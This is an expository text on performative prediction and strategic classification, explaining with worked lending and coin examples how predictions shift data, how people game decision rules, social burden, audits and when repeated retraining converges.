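Suppose an engineer knows that the coin's sensitivity is at most 0.2 and has enough tosses to ignore sampling error. With data from θ = 0, the engineer can rule out only the models below 0.08 and above 0.59. The engineer then deploys θ = 0.3 and measures a deployed risk of 0.184. On the same tosses, the model θ = 0.5 has a risk of 0.24. Deploying θ = 0.5 could lower its risk by at most 0.04, to 0.20, which is still above 0.184, so it cannot be optimal. Applying this reasoning to every model leaves only those between 0.16 and 0.37. The risk of θ = 0.3 is within 0.001 of the lowest possible.

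Ordinary bandit methods need a limit on how fast the deployed risk changes between models, including changes not caused by people's reactions. If predictions don't influence people, those methods still have to try many models, but a bank using this method can compare all of them after one deployment.

The result depends on the assumed limit on ε. If the coin's true sensitivity were 0.3, the same steps would discard the optimal model, θ = 0.5. In this example, the engineer would notice the mistake, because the tosses would change more between the two deployments than a sensitivity of 0.2 allows. The engineer would not notice if the response were stronger only for untested models.

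The full method works in rounds. It spreads its test models evenly over the remaining range, deploys them in random order, and discards models as the limits narrow. The next round repeats this with half the margin of error. With T deployments, the excess risk of the final model shrinks roughly in proportion to

T^(−1/(d + 2)),

where d measures how many different models are close to optimal and can be as large as the number of parameters. Halving the excess risk takes 8 times as many deployments when d = 1 and 4,096 times as many when d = 10. The multiplier in front of this expression falls as ε falls, so the search is much cheaper when people respond weakly.

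### Fitting a model of the response

A bank can learn faster if it assumes that people's responses follow a certain type of formula. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2023) study a method in which the bank deploys a varied set of models, fits the formula to the results, and then calculates, without further deployments, which model would be best if the fitted formula were correct.

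Lin and Zrnic illustrate the method with another coin example. The forecast θ is now the predicted chance of heads. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 + 0.2θ + 0.1θ², but the engineer assumes it is 0.5 + kθ and estimates k by trying forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, the estimate of k is 0.275, and the forecast that looks best under the assumed model is 0.81.

| Forecast | How the engineer finds it | Deployed risk |
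|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | Retraining until stable | 0.216 |
| 0.81 | Assuming a straight-line response | 0.205 |
| 1.00 | Knowing the true response | 0.200 |

The wrong formula still leads to a better forecast than retraining does, but more data of the same kind will never remove the remaining gap of 0.005.

This is an instance of a general bound. If the fitted formula's estimate of deployed risk is off by at most e for every model, the model with the lowest estimated risk is at most 2e worse than the true optimum, because the formula can underestimate the chosen model's risk by e and overestimate the optimum's by e. Part of e comes from the wrong form of the formula. The rest is sampling error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n observations, so halving it takes about four times as much data. This holds even if the predictive model has many parameters, because the bank only has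 to estimate the parameters of the response.

*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar bound on the distance between the chosen model and the optimal one if either the true or the fitted deployed risk is strongly convex. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory needed to calculate confidence intervals when predictions shift the data. Confidence intervals usually leave out error from a wrong formula.

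In simulations, correctly assuming the form of a population's response can greatly reduce the data needed to find a good model. Miller and colleagues used a credit-scoring simulator in which applicants shift their features in proportion to the model's weights. When the model's influence was weak, fitting a formula for this response produced a good model after a few thousand samples, while a derivative-free search had not finished after a million. The fitted formula had the correct form, which is the most favourable case. When Lin and Zrnic deliberately used the wrong form, their method still improved quickly at first, then levelled off at a risk that depended on how wrong the form was. Du and colleagues likewise found that fitting the response takes less data when the assumptions are accurate, and that their own search method works better when no simple formula describes the population.

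A bank with little data and a plausible account of how borrowers react should therefore start by fitting a formula for that reaction. It can check the formula by deploying the chosen model and comparing its actual risk with the predicted risk. If they differ, the bank can adjust the deployed model in small steps, which doesn't depend on the formula. Lin and Zrnic doubt that any current method works well when a firm knows almost nothing about the response and has only a moderate amount of data. They also warn that a coarse formula may fit some demographic groups badly, and that a good average fit can hide this.

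### The cost to the people involved

Most of these methods give some people predictions that the firm would not otherwise have given them. Random interest rates would show how rates affect repayment, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that lending rules are an obstacle. CheckerBoard has to deliberately misclassify some cases. In end-of-life care, the test by Gower-Winter and Krempl could mean choosing at random between palliative treatment and an attempt at a cure. Doing so just to find out whether predictions matter would be hard to justify.

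The search methods also expose people to poor models. Fitting a response requires data from widely different models, some of which will probably be bad. The method of Jagadeesan and colleagues may deploy a model that it has already ruled out if the data would help evaluate similar models. It is designed to limit the total excess risk during the search, but this risk includes only what the firm's loss function measures. A borrower who goes bankrupt after being charged a high test rate may even lower the loss if the model predicted the default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest borrowing methods from safe reinforcement learning, which restrict the options a system may try. A lender, for example, could limit how far any test rate may exceed the normal one.

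*Performative Learning Theory* describes a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. A firm cannot avoid this trade-off by making smaller test changes. If the effect on outcomes is proportional to the change, halving the change halves the effect, and the firm needs four times as many people to detect it. Suppose the property website tests errors of $5,000 instead of $10,000. It has to include four times as many sellers, so the total error doubles.

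Firms can run fewer experiments if they keep better records. Cutoffs, privacy noise and past model updates already create some of the variation that these methods need. When a model trains on its own output, a firm can learn the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining. A firm can use this variation only if it logged what it predicted for each person and when.

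## Strategic classification, where people adapt to a decision rule

To fit a formula for people's reactions, a bank needs some idea of the formula's form, which it can get from people's incentives. In strategic classification, people change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision. A bank that knows what a loan is worth to applicants and what it costs them to raise their credit scores can calculate how they will react to a rule before using it.

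### The game

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game with two players. An institution publishes a classifier f, which accepts or rejects every possible set of features. A person with features x then picks new features x′ to maximise

(benefit of acceptance) × f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is 1 if the rule accepts x′ and 0 if it does not, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. The choice of x′ that maximises this expression is the person's best response. A person the rule already accepts changes nothing. Anyone else adopts the lowest-cost features that the rule accepts, provided they cost less than acceptance is worth.

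The institution wants to classify as many people correctly as it can. Hardt and colleagues treat the changes people make to their features as cosmetic, so a person who deserved rejection before the changes still deserves it afterwards.

These assumptions determine the distribution map. D(f) is the distribution of the data after each person's original features are replaced with their best response to f, while their outcome stays the same. Outcome performativity is the reverse, since the prediction changes the outcome but not the features.

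### A cutoff for loans

Suppose 2,000 loan applicants have credit scores spread evenly between 500 and 700. Those who start at 600 or above are sound, meaning that they will repay, and the others will default. Raising a score does not change this. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant and each extra point costs 0.02, so applicants will move up by as much as 50 points. (At exactly 50 points the cost equals the benefit, and we can assume that they still move.)

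In the lender's old records, a cutoff of 600 separates the two groups perfectly, so its held-out error is zero. But once the lender publishes this cutoff, everyone who starts between 550 and 600 moves up to 600 and gets a loan. The lender therefore accepts 500 people who will default, and its error rate rises to 25%. The new data have a gap between 550 and 600 and a spike of 500 extra people at 600.

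A lender that expects this can set the cutoff at 650. Only applicants who start at 600 or above find it worthwhile to reach 650, so the lender makes no errors. But the 500 sound applicants who start between 600 and 650 have to raise their scores to get loans they would have repaid anyway. They spend 0.5 each on average, and the lender learns only what their original scores would have shown.

With the cutoff at 600, the 500 applicants who adapted also spent an average of 0.5 each, but they later defaulted. Under the more accurate rule, people who repay spend this instead.

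### Social burden

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) introduced social burden as a measure of this cost. A classifier's social burden is the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to bear to be sure of getting it. With a cutoff of 650, half of the sound applicants would bear no cost and the other half would bear 0.5 on average, so the social burden is 0.25.

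| Cutoff | Lowest starting score that gets a loan | Unsound applicants accepted | Sound applicants rejected | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 625 | 575 | 250 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 650 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 675 | 625 | 0 | 250 | 0.56 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. They assume that it takes more effort to reach features associated with a higher chance of repayment, and none to move to features associated with a lower one. Any classifier then works like a cutoff on the chance of repayment, because people move to the accepted features that take the least effort to reach. To be more accurate than it would be with a cutoff chosen without accounting for gaming, the institution has to set a higher cutoff, which always increases the social burden.

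The institution doesn't have to choose the most accurate cutoff. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation that uses a model to decide who gets help after a disaster. It cannot afford to help everyone who games the rule, but the people who most need help may find it hardest to prove their need. An intermediate cutoff may therefore be best.

In the loan example, every cutoff from 625 to 650 is stable. At 625, half of the people who moved up to the cutoff are sound and half are unsound, so the lender would gain nothing by rejecting them all. Nobody has a score between 575 and 625 any more, so lowering the cutoff slightly would not change any decisions on the current data. Milli and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the stable cutoffs form a range, and the highest is optimal for the lender. The best stable cutoff for the lender is therefore the worst one for sound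 applicants.

### Groups with different costs

Suppose a second group of 2,000 applicants has the same spread of scores, but raising a score costs them 0.04 per point, perhaps because they have less money to pay off debts. They will raise their scores by at most 25 points, so with a cutoff of 650, the lender rejects the 250 sound applicants in this group who start between 600 and 625. The group's social burden is 0.5, twice that of the first group.

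If one group's costs are κ times the other's and sound applicants have the same features in both, the gap in social burden is (κ − 1) times the burden of the group with lower costs. Raising the cutoff to prevent gaming increases that burden and therefore widens the gap.

Equality of opportunity, a common fairness test, checks whether an institution accepts the same share of qualified people from each group. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that a classifier can pass this test and still have a large gap in social burden. With a cutoff of 625, the lender accepts every sound applicant in both groups, but those in the second group pay twice as much on average.

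A gap can also arise when both groups have the same costs. Milli and colleagues studied 301,536 US credit scores, and counted borrowers as defaulting if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days. Among borrowers who did not default, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so they would need to gain more points to reach a given cutoff. This gap grows as the cutoff rises. The scores and defaults are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed a fixed cost per point rather than measuring what borrowers spend.

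### Finding the best classifier

With a single score, a lender can find the best cutoff by trying each one. Hardt and colleagues extended this method to features of any kind, provided that the cost is separable, which means that it has the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

The cost is then an amount that depends on the new features minus an amount that depends on the old ones, or zero if the difference is negative. For example, a family with 50 books that wants to look like a family with 100 pays for 50 more.

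Under separable costs, everyone who games the rule can move to the accepted features with the lowest value of c₂. The institution loses nothing by accepting all features with that value or higher, so it only has to choose a cutoff. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm takes labelled examples from before the rule existed. For each possible cutoff, it calculates who would reach it and counts the resulting errors, then picks the cutoff with the fewest. With enough examples, the resulting classifier is almost as accurate as any classifier can be once people have responded.

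This algorithm uses only old data, but the institution also has to know the cost function, and the data have to show people's features before any gaming. Hardt and colleagues tested how much errors in the cost function matter, using spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their method beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of spammers' costs was quite inaccurate and there was only a little gaming.

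The problem is much harder when costs are not separable. Suppose some changes are easy only for people with certain starting features. If the institution accepts a profile, it also lets in everyone who can reach that profile, whether or not they deserve acceptance. The people who can reach one profile may overlap with those who can reach another, so the institution has to find the best combination of profiles, and each additional profile doubles the number of combinations. Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even if the institution already knows who deserves acceptance.

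An institution might settle for a classifier that it cannot improve by changing its decision on any single profile. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even such a local optimum is PLS-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of local search problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Their proof starts with one of these problems, in which the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that moving any single point to the other group would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. They translate points into applicant profiles and links into pairs of applicants, so a solution to the classification problem would also solve the network problem. Nobody has determined how hard it is to find a stable classifier in the standard game, but they suspect that it may be easier.

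### When gaming makes a rule unlearnable

Besides computing time, gaming can increase the number of examples needed to learn a rule, and in some cases no number is enough. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) constructs a set of simple rules that is easy to learn until people can change their features slightly.

Learning theorists measure the complexity of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the size of the largest group of applicants for which some rule in the set produces each possible pattern of acceptances and rejections. Cutoffs on a score have a VC dimension of 1, because a cutoff can accept or reject any single applicant but cannot accept someone with 600 and reject someone with 650. An institution can learn a good rule from a finite number of examples exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

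The construction has one rule for every set of whole numbers from 1 to n. The rule for {1, 3} accepts only the points 1.101 and 3.101. The digits after the decimal point record the set, with a 1 in the first and third places. The rule for {1, 2} accepts only 1.11 and 2.11. No two rules accept the same point, so one accepted example identifies the rule, and the VC dimension is 1.

Now suppose n people are at 1⅓, 2⅓, 3⅓ and so on, and each can move by up to 1/3. Under the rule for {1, 3}, the people at 1⅓ and 3⅓ can reach 1.101 and 3.101, but the person at 2⅓ cannot reach any accepted point. Every possible group of these n people has a rule that accepts exactly that group, so seeing what happens to some of them provides no information about the others. The VC dimension has risen from 1 to n, and Filmus and colleagues extend the construction to make it infinite.

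Real lenders do not use rules that hide information in decimal places. Filmus and colleagues show that learnability is guaranteed if one formula with a fixed number of parameters can describe the rules and another can describe how far people can move. The formulas may use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This covers linear classifiers, many decision trees and neural networks of a fixed design. The counterexample shows that a simple set of rules and a simple limit on movement do not guarantee learnability, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary credit scoring to be unlearnable.

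### Gaming and real improvement

In the loan example, raising a score never makes anyone more likely to repay. In practice, an applicant might raise it by paying off debts, which could make repayment easier. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) distinguishes causal features, which affect a person's true outcome, from proxy features, which do not. A student who changes schools to get a better class rank is gaming an admissions rule, while one who studies more is improving.

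The best cutoff depends heavily on whether people game the score or actually improve. Suppose that anyone who raises their score to 600 becomes a sound borrower. Every cutoff from 600 to 650 is then free of errors, so the lender can't choose between them on accuracy. But a cutoff of 600 leads 500 applicants to become sound borrowers, while a cutoff of 650 improves nobody and makes 500 people who were already sound go to the trouble of raising their scores.

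*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) studies a less extreme case, in which the chance of repayment rises gradually with the score. It proves that the most accurate cutoff in this case lies between the one chosen by ignoring people's responses and the one chosen by assuming every response is gaming.

To choose this cutoff, the lender needs to know whether people who change their features will repay, which it cannot observe before deployment. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate repayment from old records by assuming that people who reach a score of 620 will repay as often as those who had 620 all along. Old records cannot confirm this causal assumption.

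Suppose that 90% of past borrowers with a certificate from a budgeting course repaid, compared with 60% of those without one. The course may teach people to manage money, or careful people may be more likely to take it. If the lender starts to favour applicants with certificates, more people will take the course. Under the first explanation, 90% of these new certificate holders would repay, and under the second only 60%. The past records fit both explanations, so a lender that wants to reward improvement has to find out what causes repayment, through an experiment or from outside knowledge.

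Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied how to design rules that encourage effort rather than gaming. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt distinguished gaming from improvement by the causal relationships among features. As Podimata describes, work of this second kind uses causal graphs, which have an arrow from each cause to its effect. A lender can use such a graph to work out whether a rule rewards improvement, but errors in the arrows can make the answer wrong.

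### Do people make the best response?

People change what they report when a decision depends on it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a study of a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. The added question made people underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula that determined eligibility for social programmes, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

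The standard game also assumes that everyone knows the exact rule, calculates the easiest way to satisfy it, and carries this out perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that these assumptions lead to wrong predictions about the population as a whole. If the assumptions held, data collected under a cutoff would show a spike at the cutoff and a gap just below it, as in the loan example.

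US credit scores from 2003 show no spike at 620, although lenders commonly used that score as the cutoff for their best rates. Lenders also used other information and different cutoffs, which might have blurred a spike. Restaurant ratings on Yelp do not cluster at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, even though an extra half star brings in customers. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did cluster at the pass mark, because the teachers who graded the exams nudged students over it. The clusters disappeared after grading was reformed in 2012. Teachers could produce them because they knew the cutoff and controlled the scores exactly, while students could only study more.

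Allowing costs to vary between people does not remove the spike or the gap. It changes who moves, but everyone who moves still stops exactly at the cutoff. In reality, some people try and fall short, and others go further than they need to.

### What goes wrong if the model of people is wrong

The assumption of perfect responses affects which cutoffs are stable. Suppose that 10% of the 2,000 loan applicants, chosen at random, never change their scores. With a cutoff of 650, the lender now rejects 50 sound applicants whose scores stayed between 600 and 650. Nobody else has a score in that range, so judging by the latest data, lowering the cutoff to 600 would add 50 good borrowers and no bad ones. If the lender lowers it, 450 unsound applicants raise their scores to 600.

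Retraining then raises the cutoff one point at a time, as the lender tries to exclude the people who have just reached it. At 624, another increase would exclude too many sound applicants, and the lender does better on the latest data by going back to 600, where the cycle starts again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, in a general version of this setting, no stable cutoff exists if even a tiny fraction of people fail to respond while the rest respond perfectly.

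A lender that assumes perfect responses may also set its cutoff too high. Suppose applicants move up by at most 25 points, because they underestimate the value of a loan or give up early. The best cutoff is then 625, with no errors and a social burden of 0.06. A lender that expects them to move 50 points chooses 650, rejects 250 sound applicants and raises the burden to 0.25. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the standard model leads to the highest cutoff, and therefore the largest social burden, among a wide range of models of behaviour. Under some further mild conditions, the range includes any model in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and lowering the cutoff never causes anyone to be rejected.

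Their alternative is the noisy response model, in which each person makes the best response to a version of the rule that contains a small random error. If the real cutoff is 650, an applicant who starts at 610 and believes it is 640 incurs a cost of 0.6 and gets rejected. One who believes it is 655 gets the loan but incurs 0.1 more cost than necessary. Across many people, these errors spread out the spike and fill the gap, so a small change in the rule no longer causes a jump in the data.

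In the noisy response model, at least one cutoff is locally stable, even if some people never respond. This means that small adjustments to the cutoff do not reduce errors on the data it produces. The best cutoff is lower than it would be if people responded perfectly. A lender can study individuals to estimate their costs and the size of their mistakes, then use these estimates to calculate D(θ) before it deploys a classifier. But the model assumes that people's mistakes are random, and they may be systematic.

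### Mistakes in reading a rule

Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested how well people respond to a rule when they can see it. They asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative on applying to college. Participants saw a bar chart of the true weight that an AI system gave each feature, such as the résumé or the cover letter, when predicting admission. They divided 10 hours of work among the features. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature improved it by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each hour after that by 1.

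The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see two or four features, with weights that were either similar or unequal.

| Features | Weights | Participants | Found the best division of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 27 | 21 |
| Four | Similar | 25 | 14 |
| Two | Unequal | 24 | 5 |
| Four | Unequal | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important feature, by an average of 2.1 hours with two features and 4.1 hours with four. In the version with four unequal weights, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on a LinkedIn profile, although all of that time was wasted. These errors have a consistent direction, so random noise around the true rule would not describe them well. However, the groups were small, and the participants' own college admission was not at stake.

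Ebrahimi and colleagues show that an institution can lose as well as benefit when people are bad at gaming its rule. If many qualified people misread the rule and fall just short of the cutoff, while unqualified people happen to overshoot it, the institution makes more errors than it would if everyone had responded perfectly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* tries to build such biases into the classifier's training by using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities.

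When an institution keeps its rule secret, people have to guess it, and they make different mistakes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) warns that a classifier designed to withstand gaming can then give misleading results, because it relies on people responding to the actual rule. Suppose the lender secretly raises its cutoff from 600 to 650, but applicants still believe it is 600. The 500 sound applicants between 600 and 650 see no reason to raise their scores, so the lender rejects them all. Its error rate is 25%, the same as if it had published the cutoff of 600 and ignored gaming.

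### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested strategic classification outside the laboratory, with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it recorded. The app imitated digital credit apps, which use such data to decide how much someone can borrow.

The researchers first measured how hard it was for people to change their behaviour by offering them randomly chosen payments for particular changes, such as making more calls in a week or receiving fewer text messages. People changed outgoing calls and texts more easily than incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages.

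The researchers used these costs to build a decision rule that anticipates gaming. It gives less weight to behaviour that people can easily change, so it fits the original data slightly worse than a standard rule. They then offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Only some participants saw how the rule worked.

Revealing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average. The loss was about 8% for the rule designed to account for gaming. The standard rule would have scored better on held-out data, because the people in those data had no reason to change how they used their phones.

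Jagadeesan and colleagues report that participants in the experiment who saw the rule's weights tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see the weights often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. A rule based on estimated costs can therefore work better than a standard one even when people respond imperfectly.

The app paid people for looking rich or intelligent, and they did not have to repay anything. The 8% figure may not apply to a real lender, whose borrowers have more money at stake and more time to learn. Milli and colleagues describe self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Information can spread this way long after a short experiment ends.

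Björkegren and colleagues caution against discarding every feature that people can manipulate. If reliable borrowers can change some behaviour more easily than unreliable ones, the change helps to identify them. A lender could then predict repayment better than if nobody gamed the rule.

### Audits

So far, the institution has been able to respond to gaming only by changing the classifier. Real lenders also ask for payslips and bank statements. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study an institution that chooses both a classifier and an audit policy. The policy sets a probability of detecting a false claim about each feature, and a penalty for anyone caught. If detection has probability p, and Δ is the difference between being accepted and being caught, then faking a feature costs

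cost of the fake + p × Δ.

In their example, an applicant below the cutoff can earn a credential for 0.6, fake a higher income for 0.3 or fake an asset report for 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so Δ is 2.

| Chance of detection | Cost of earning the credential | Cost of faking income | Cost of faking assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

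The applicant fakes the assets if the chance of detection is 5%, but earns the credential if it is 40%. Whether people game a rule or improve therefore depends on enforcement as well as on the features the rule uses. Audits also let a lender keep using a feature that predicts repayment well but is easy to fake. Without audits, the lender would have to give that feature less weight or drop it.

A 40% detection rate is higher than needed to deter this applicant, because faking assets stops being worthwhile when 0.2 + 2p reaches 0.6, at p = 20%. More auditing would cost money and lead to more false accusations against honest applicants without preventing any more fakes. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that in their model, welfare is highest with just enough auditing to deter gaming.

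The applicants in the original loan example are harder to deter because they have no honest way to become sound. Someone with a score of 599 can fake the one point they need at a cost of 0.02 and get a loan worth 1. The expected penalty therefore has to be at least 0.98, so if Δ is again 2, the lender has to detect at least 49% of fakes. If it does, it can return the cutoff to 600, and sound applicants no longer have to pay for extra points.

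Applicants care only about the product of p and Δ, so a lender can deter them equally well with frequent checks and mild penalties or with rare checks and severe ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that loses nothing from false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, because checks cost money. Someone concerned with everyone's welfare would prefer more checks and milder penalties, because some of the people penalized are innocent.

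## When repeated retraining settles

Many companies retrain their models on a schedule. A bank might deploy a model for a quarter, fit a new one to the quarter's data, deploy that, and so on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. Write G(θ) for the best fit to the data that model θ brings about:

G(θ) = the model φ with the lowest Risk(φ, D(θ)).

Retraining replaces θ with G(θ), then G(θ) with G(G(θ)), and so on. A stable model is one for which G(θ) = θ.

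For the biased coin, G(θ) = 0.2 + 0.2θ. The table follows a team that starts by always forecasting 1/2, which means θ = 0.

| Times retrained | θ | Distance from the stable model | Deployed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1940 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.1886 |
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.002 | 0.1877 |
| 4 | 0.2496 | 0.0004 | 0.1875 |

Each round leaves a fifth of the previous distance, because changing θ changes the coin's bias by only a fifth as much.

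When predictions are self-negating, retraining overshoots. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner et al., 2020) describes a service that forecasts driving times, where a long forecast keeps drivers away and so shortens the drive. Suppose a drive normally takes 30 minutes, rain adds 12, and each minute of forecast above 30 shortens the drive by half a minute. A forecast of 42 minutes for rainy days then leads to drives of 36 minutes. Retraining gives forecasts of 36, 39, 37.5 and 38.25, which approach 38 from alternating sides.

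### The contraction theorem

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining settles in this way whenever the model's influence is weak enough. They measure influence by the ratio ρ = εβ/γ, where ε is the sensitivity, β is the loss's smoothness and γ is its strong convexity. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by ρ or less. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that measuring the parameters in different units changes ε, β and γ but not ρ.

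The proof takes two models, θ and φ, that are a distance d apart, and compares the slope of the risk at one point, G(φ), on the data from each model.

1. On the data from φ, the slope at G(φ) is zero, because the risk is lowest there.
2. The data from θ differ from the data from φ by at most εd. Moving the data by one unit changes the slope by at most β, so on the data from θ, the slope at G(φ) is at most εβd.
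3. On the data from θ, the risk is lowest at G(θ). Strong convexity means that the slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from that point, so the slope at G(φ) is at least γ times the distance between G(θ) and G(φ).

Combining the last two steps gives

distance between G(θ) and G(φ) ≤ (εβ/γ) × d = ρd.

(The first step assumes that G(φ) is not at the edge of the allowed range, but a small change to the argument covers that case.)

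Retraining is therefore a contraction, meaning that it brings any two models closer together. There cannot be two stable models, because retraining would have to bring them closer while leaving both unchanged. At least one must exist, because each update is at most ρ times as large as the last, so the models converge to one that retraining does not change. Setting φ to this stable model in the inequality shows that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

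Lee and Zrnic note that strong convexity only has to hold for the average loss, on every distribution that could arise, which is a weaker condition than requiring it for each data point. Squared loss, for example, is not strongly convex for the sale of a single flat, because many combinations of a base price and a price per square metre fit that sale perfectly. Sales of flats of different sizes determine both numbers, so the average loss over them curves upwards in every direction.

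### How many rounds it takes

If ρ = 0.5, seven rounds are enough to reduce the distance a hundredfold, because 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. If ρ = 0.95, it can take 90 rounds. For a bank that retrains every quarter, that is less than two years in the first case and more than 22 in the second. The theory assumes that nothing else about the bank's borrowers changes in that time.

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that ρ is the best possible factor for plain retraining without further assumptions. The coin example already shows this, since its ρ is 0.2 and its distance shrinks by exactly that factor.

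A bank cannot learn ρ from held-out data, but it can compare the sizes of its own updates. In the coin example, the updates were 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008, each a fifth of the one before. If each update is r times the size of the previous one, with r below 1, the remaining distance to the stable model is r/(1 − r) times the latest update. This distance equals the latest update when r = 0.5, but is 19 times as large when r = 0.95. A bank that stops retraining because its model has barely changed may therefore still be far from the stable model.

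### What happens without the conditions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. Their example without strong convexity has parameters between −1 and 1, an outcome y that always equals εθ, and the loss βyθ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so it has no curvature. The risk of a model φ on the data from θ is

Risk(φ, D(θ)) = εβθφ.

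Let ε = 0.01 and β = 1, and suppose the first model is θ = 0.5. The risk of φ is 0.005φ, which is lowest at φ = −1. Once the team deploys −1, the risk of φ becomes −0.01φ, which is lowest at φ = 1. Deploying 1 makes −1 the best fit again, so retraining keeps alternating between the two. In this cycle, each new model has a risk of −0.01 on the data used to train it and a risk of +0.01 once deployed. The model θ = 0 is both stable and optimal, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point.

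Making ε smaller does not help, because without curvature even the slightest tilt in the risk moves the best fit to one end of the range. In ordinary supervised learning, convexity without strong convexity may slow training, but training can still reach the lowest risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the difference by comparing how much a round of retraining lowers the risk on the current data with how much the resulting shift in the data raises it. The increase can be proportional to the square of the change in the model. Strong convexity guarantees a decrease that is also proportional to the square, so the decrease can outweigh the increase if the model's influence on the data is weak.

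Smoothness rules out losses whose slope jumps when the data move slightly. The counterexample uses the same outcome, y = εθ, and the loss

C × max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)².

The first term falls until yθ reaches −1, where it abruptly stops falling. With ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 100, the first term dominates until that point. If the deployed model is 2, then y = 0.2 and the best fit is −5. Deploying −5 gives y = −0.5, for which the best fit is 2 again.

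Retraining can also fail to settle when ρ is 1 or more, or when people respond to a threshold. These examples don't show that it must fail whenever a condition is missing.

### A simulation with credit data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested retraining on records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring data set, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The lender predicts default with logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of a person's features and converts that sum to a probability. A penalty on large weights makes the loss strongly convex.

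Borrowers can change three of their ten features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many property loans they have. The simulation assumes that they want a low predicted risk of default and that the cost of a change grows with its square. Each of the three features then moves from x to

x − ε × (the model's weight on that feature).

As in standard strategic classification, these changes do not affect who defaults.

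Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 fell within the theorem's limit. At that value, a feature with a weight of 1 moves by a hundredth of a standard deviation, which a lender would hardly notice. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later used the same simulator with ε = 100, roughly 10,000 times the theorem's limit, and retraining still converged to the stable model.

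The simulated response is mild in that everyone shifts a given feature by the same amount, which preserves the differences the model uses to tell borrowers apart. People who respond to a cutoff don't all shift by the same amount, and nobody measured how the real borrowers responded. The simulation therefore shows that the theorem's limit can be very conservative, but a lender can't use it to predict whether its own retraining will settle.

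### Deploying after every case or only rarely

The theorem assumes the bank knows the whole distribution D(θ) in every round, but a real bank sees only a sample. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining on samples gets close to the stable model and stays there if ρ is below 1/2, but their proof requires very large samples. With ten features and one outcome per person, halving the permitted distance from the stable model multiplies the required sample size by 2¹¹, or 2,048.

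Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found much better guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training large models. After each case, the method moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss on that case. Normally, only the number of steps matters. When predictions are performative, the bank also has to decide when to deploy the updated model, because only deployment changes the data.

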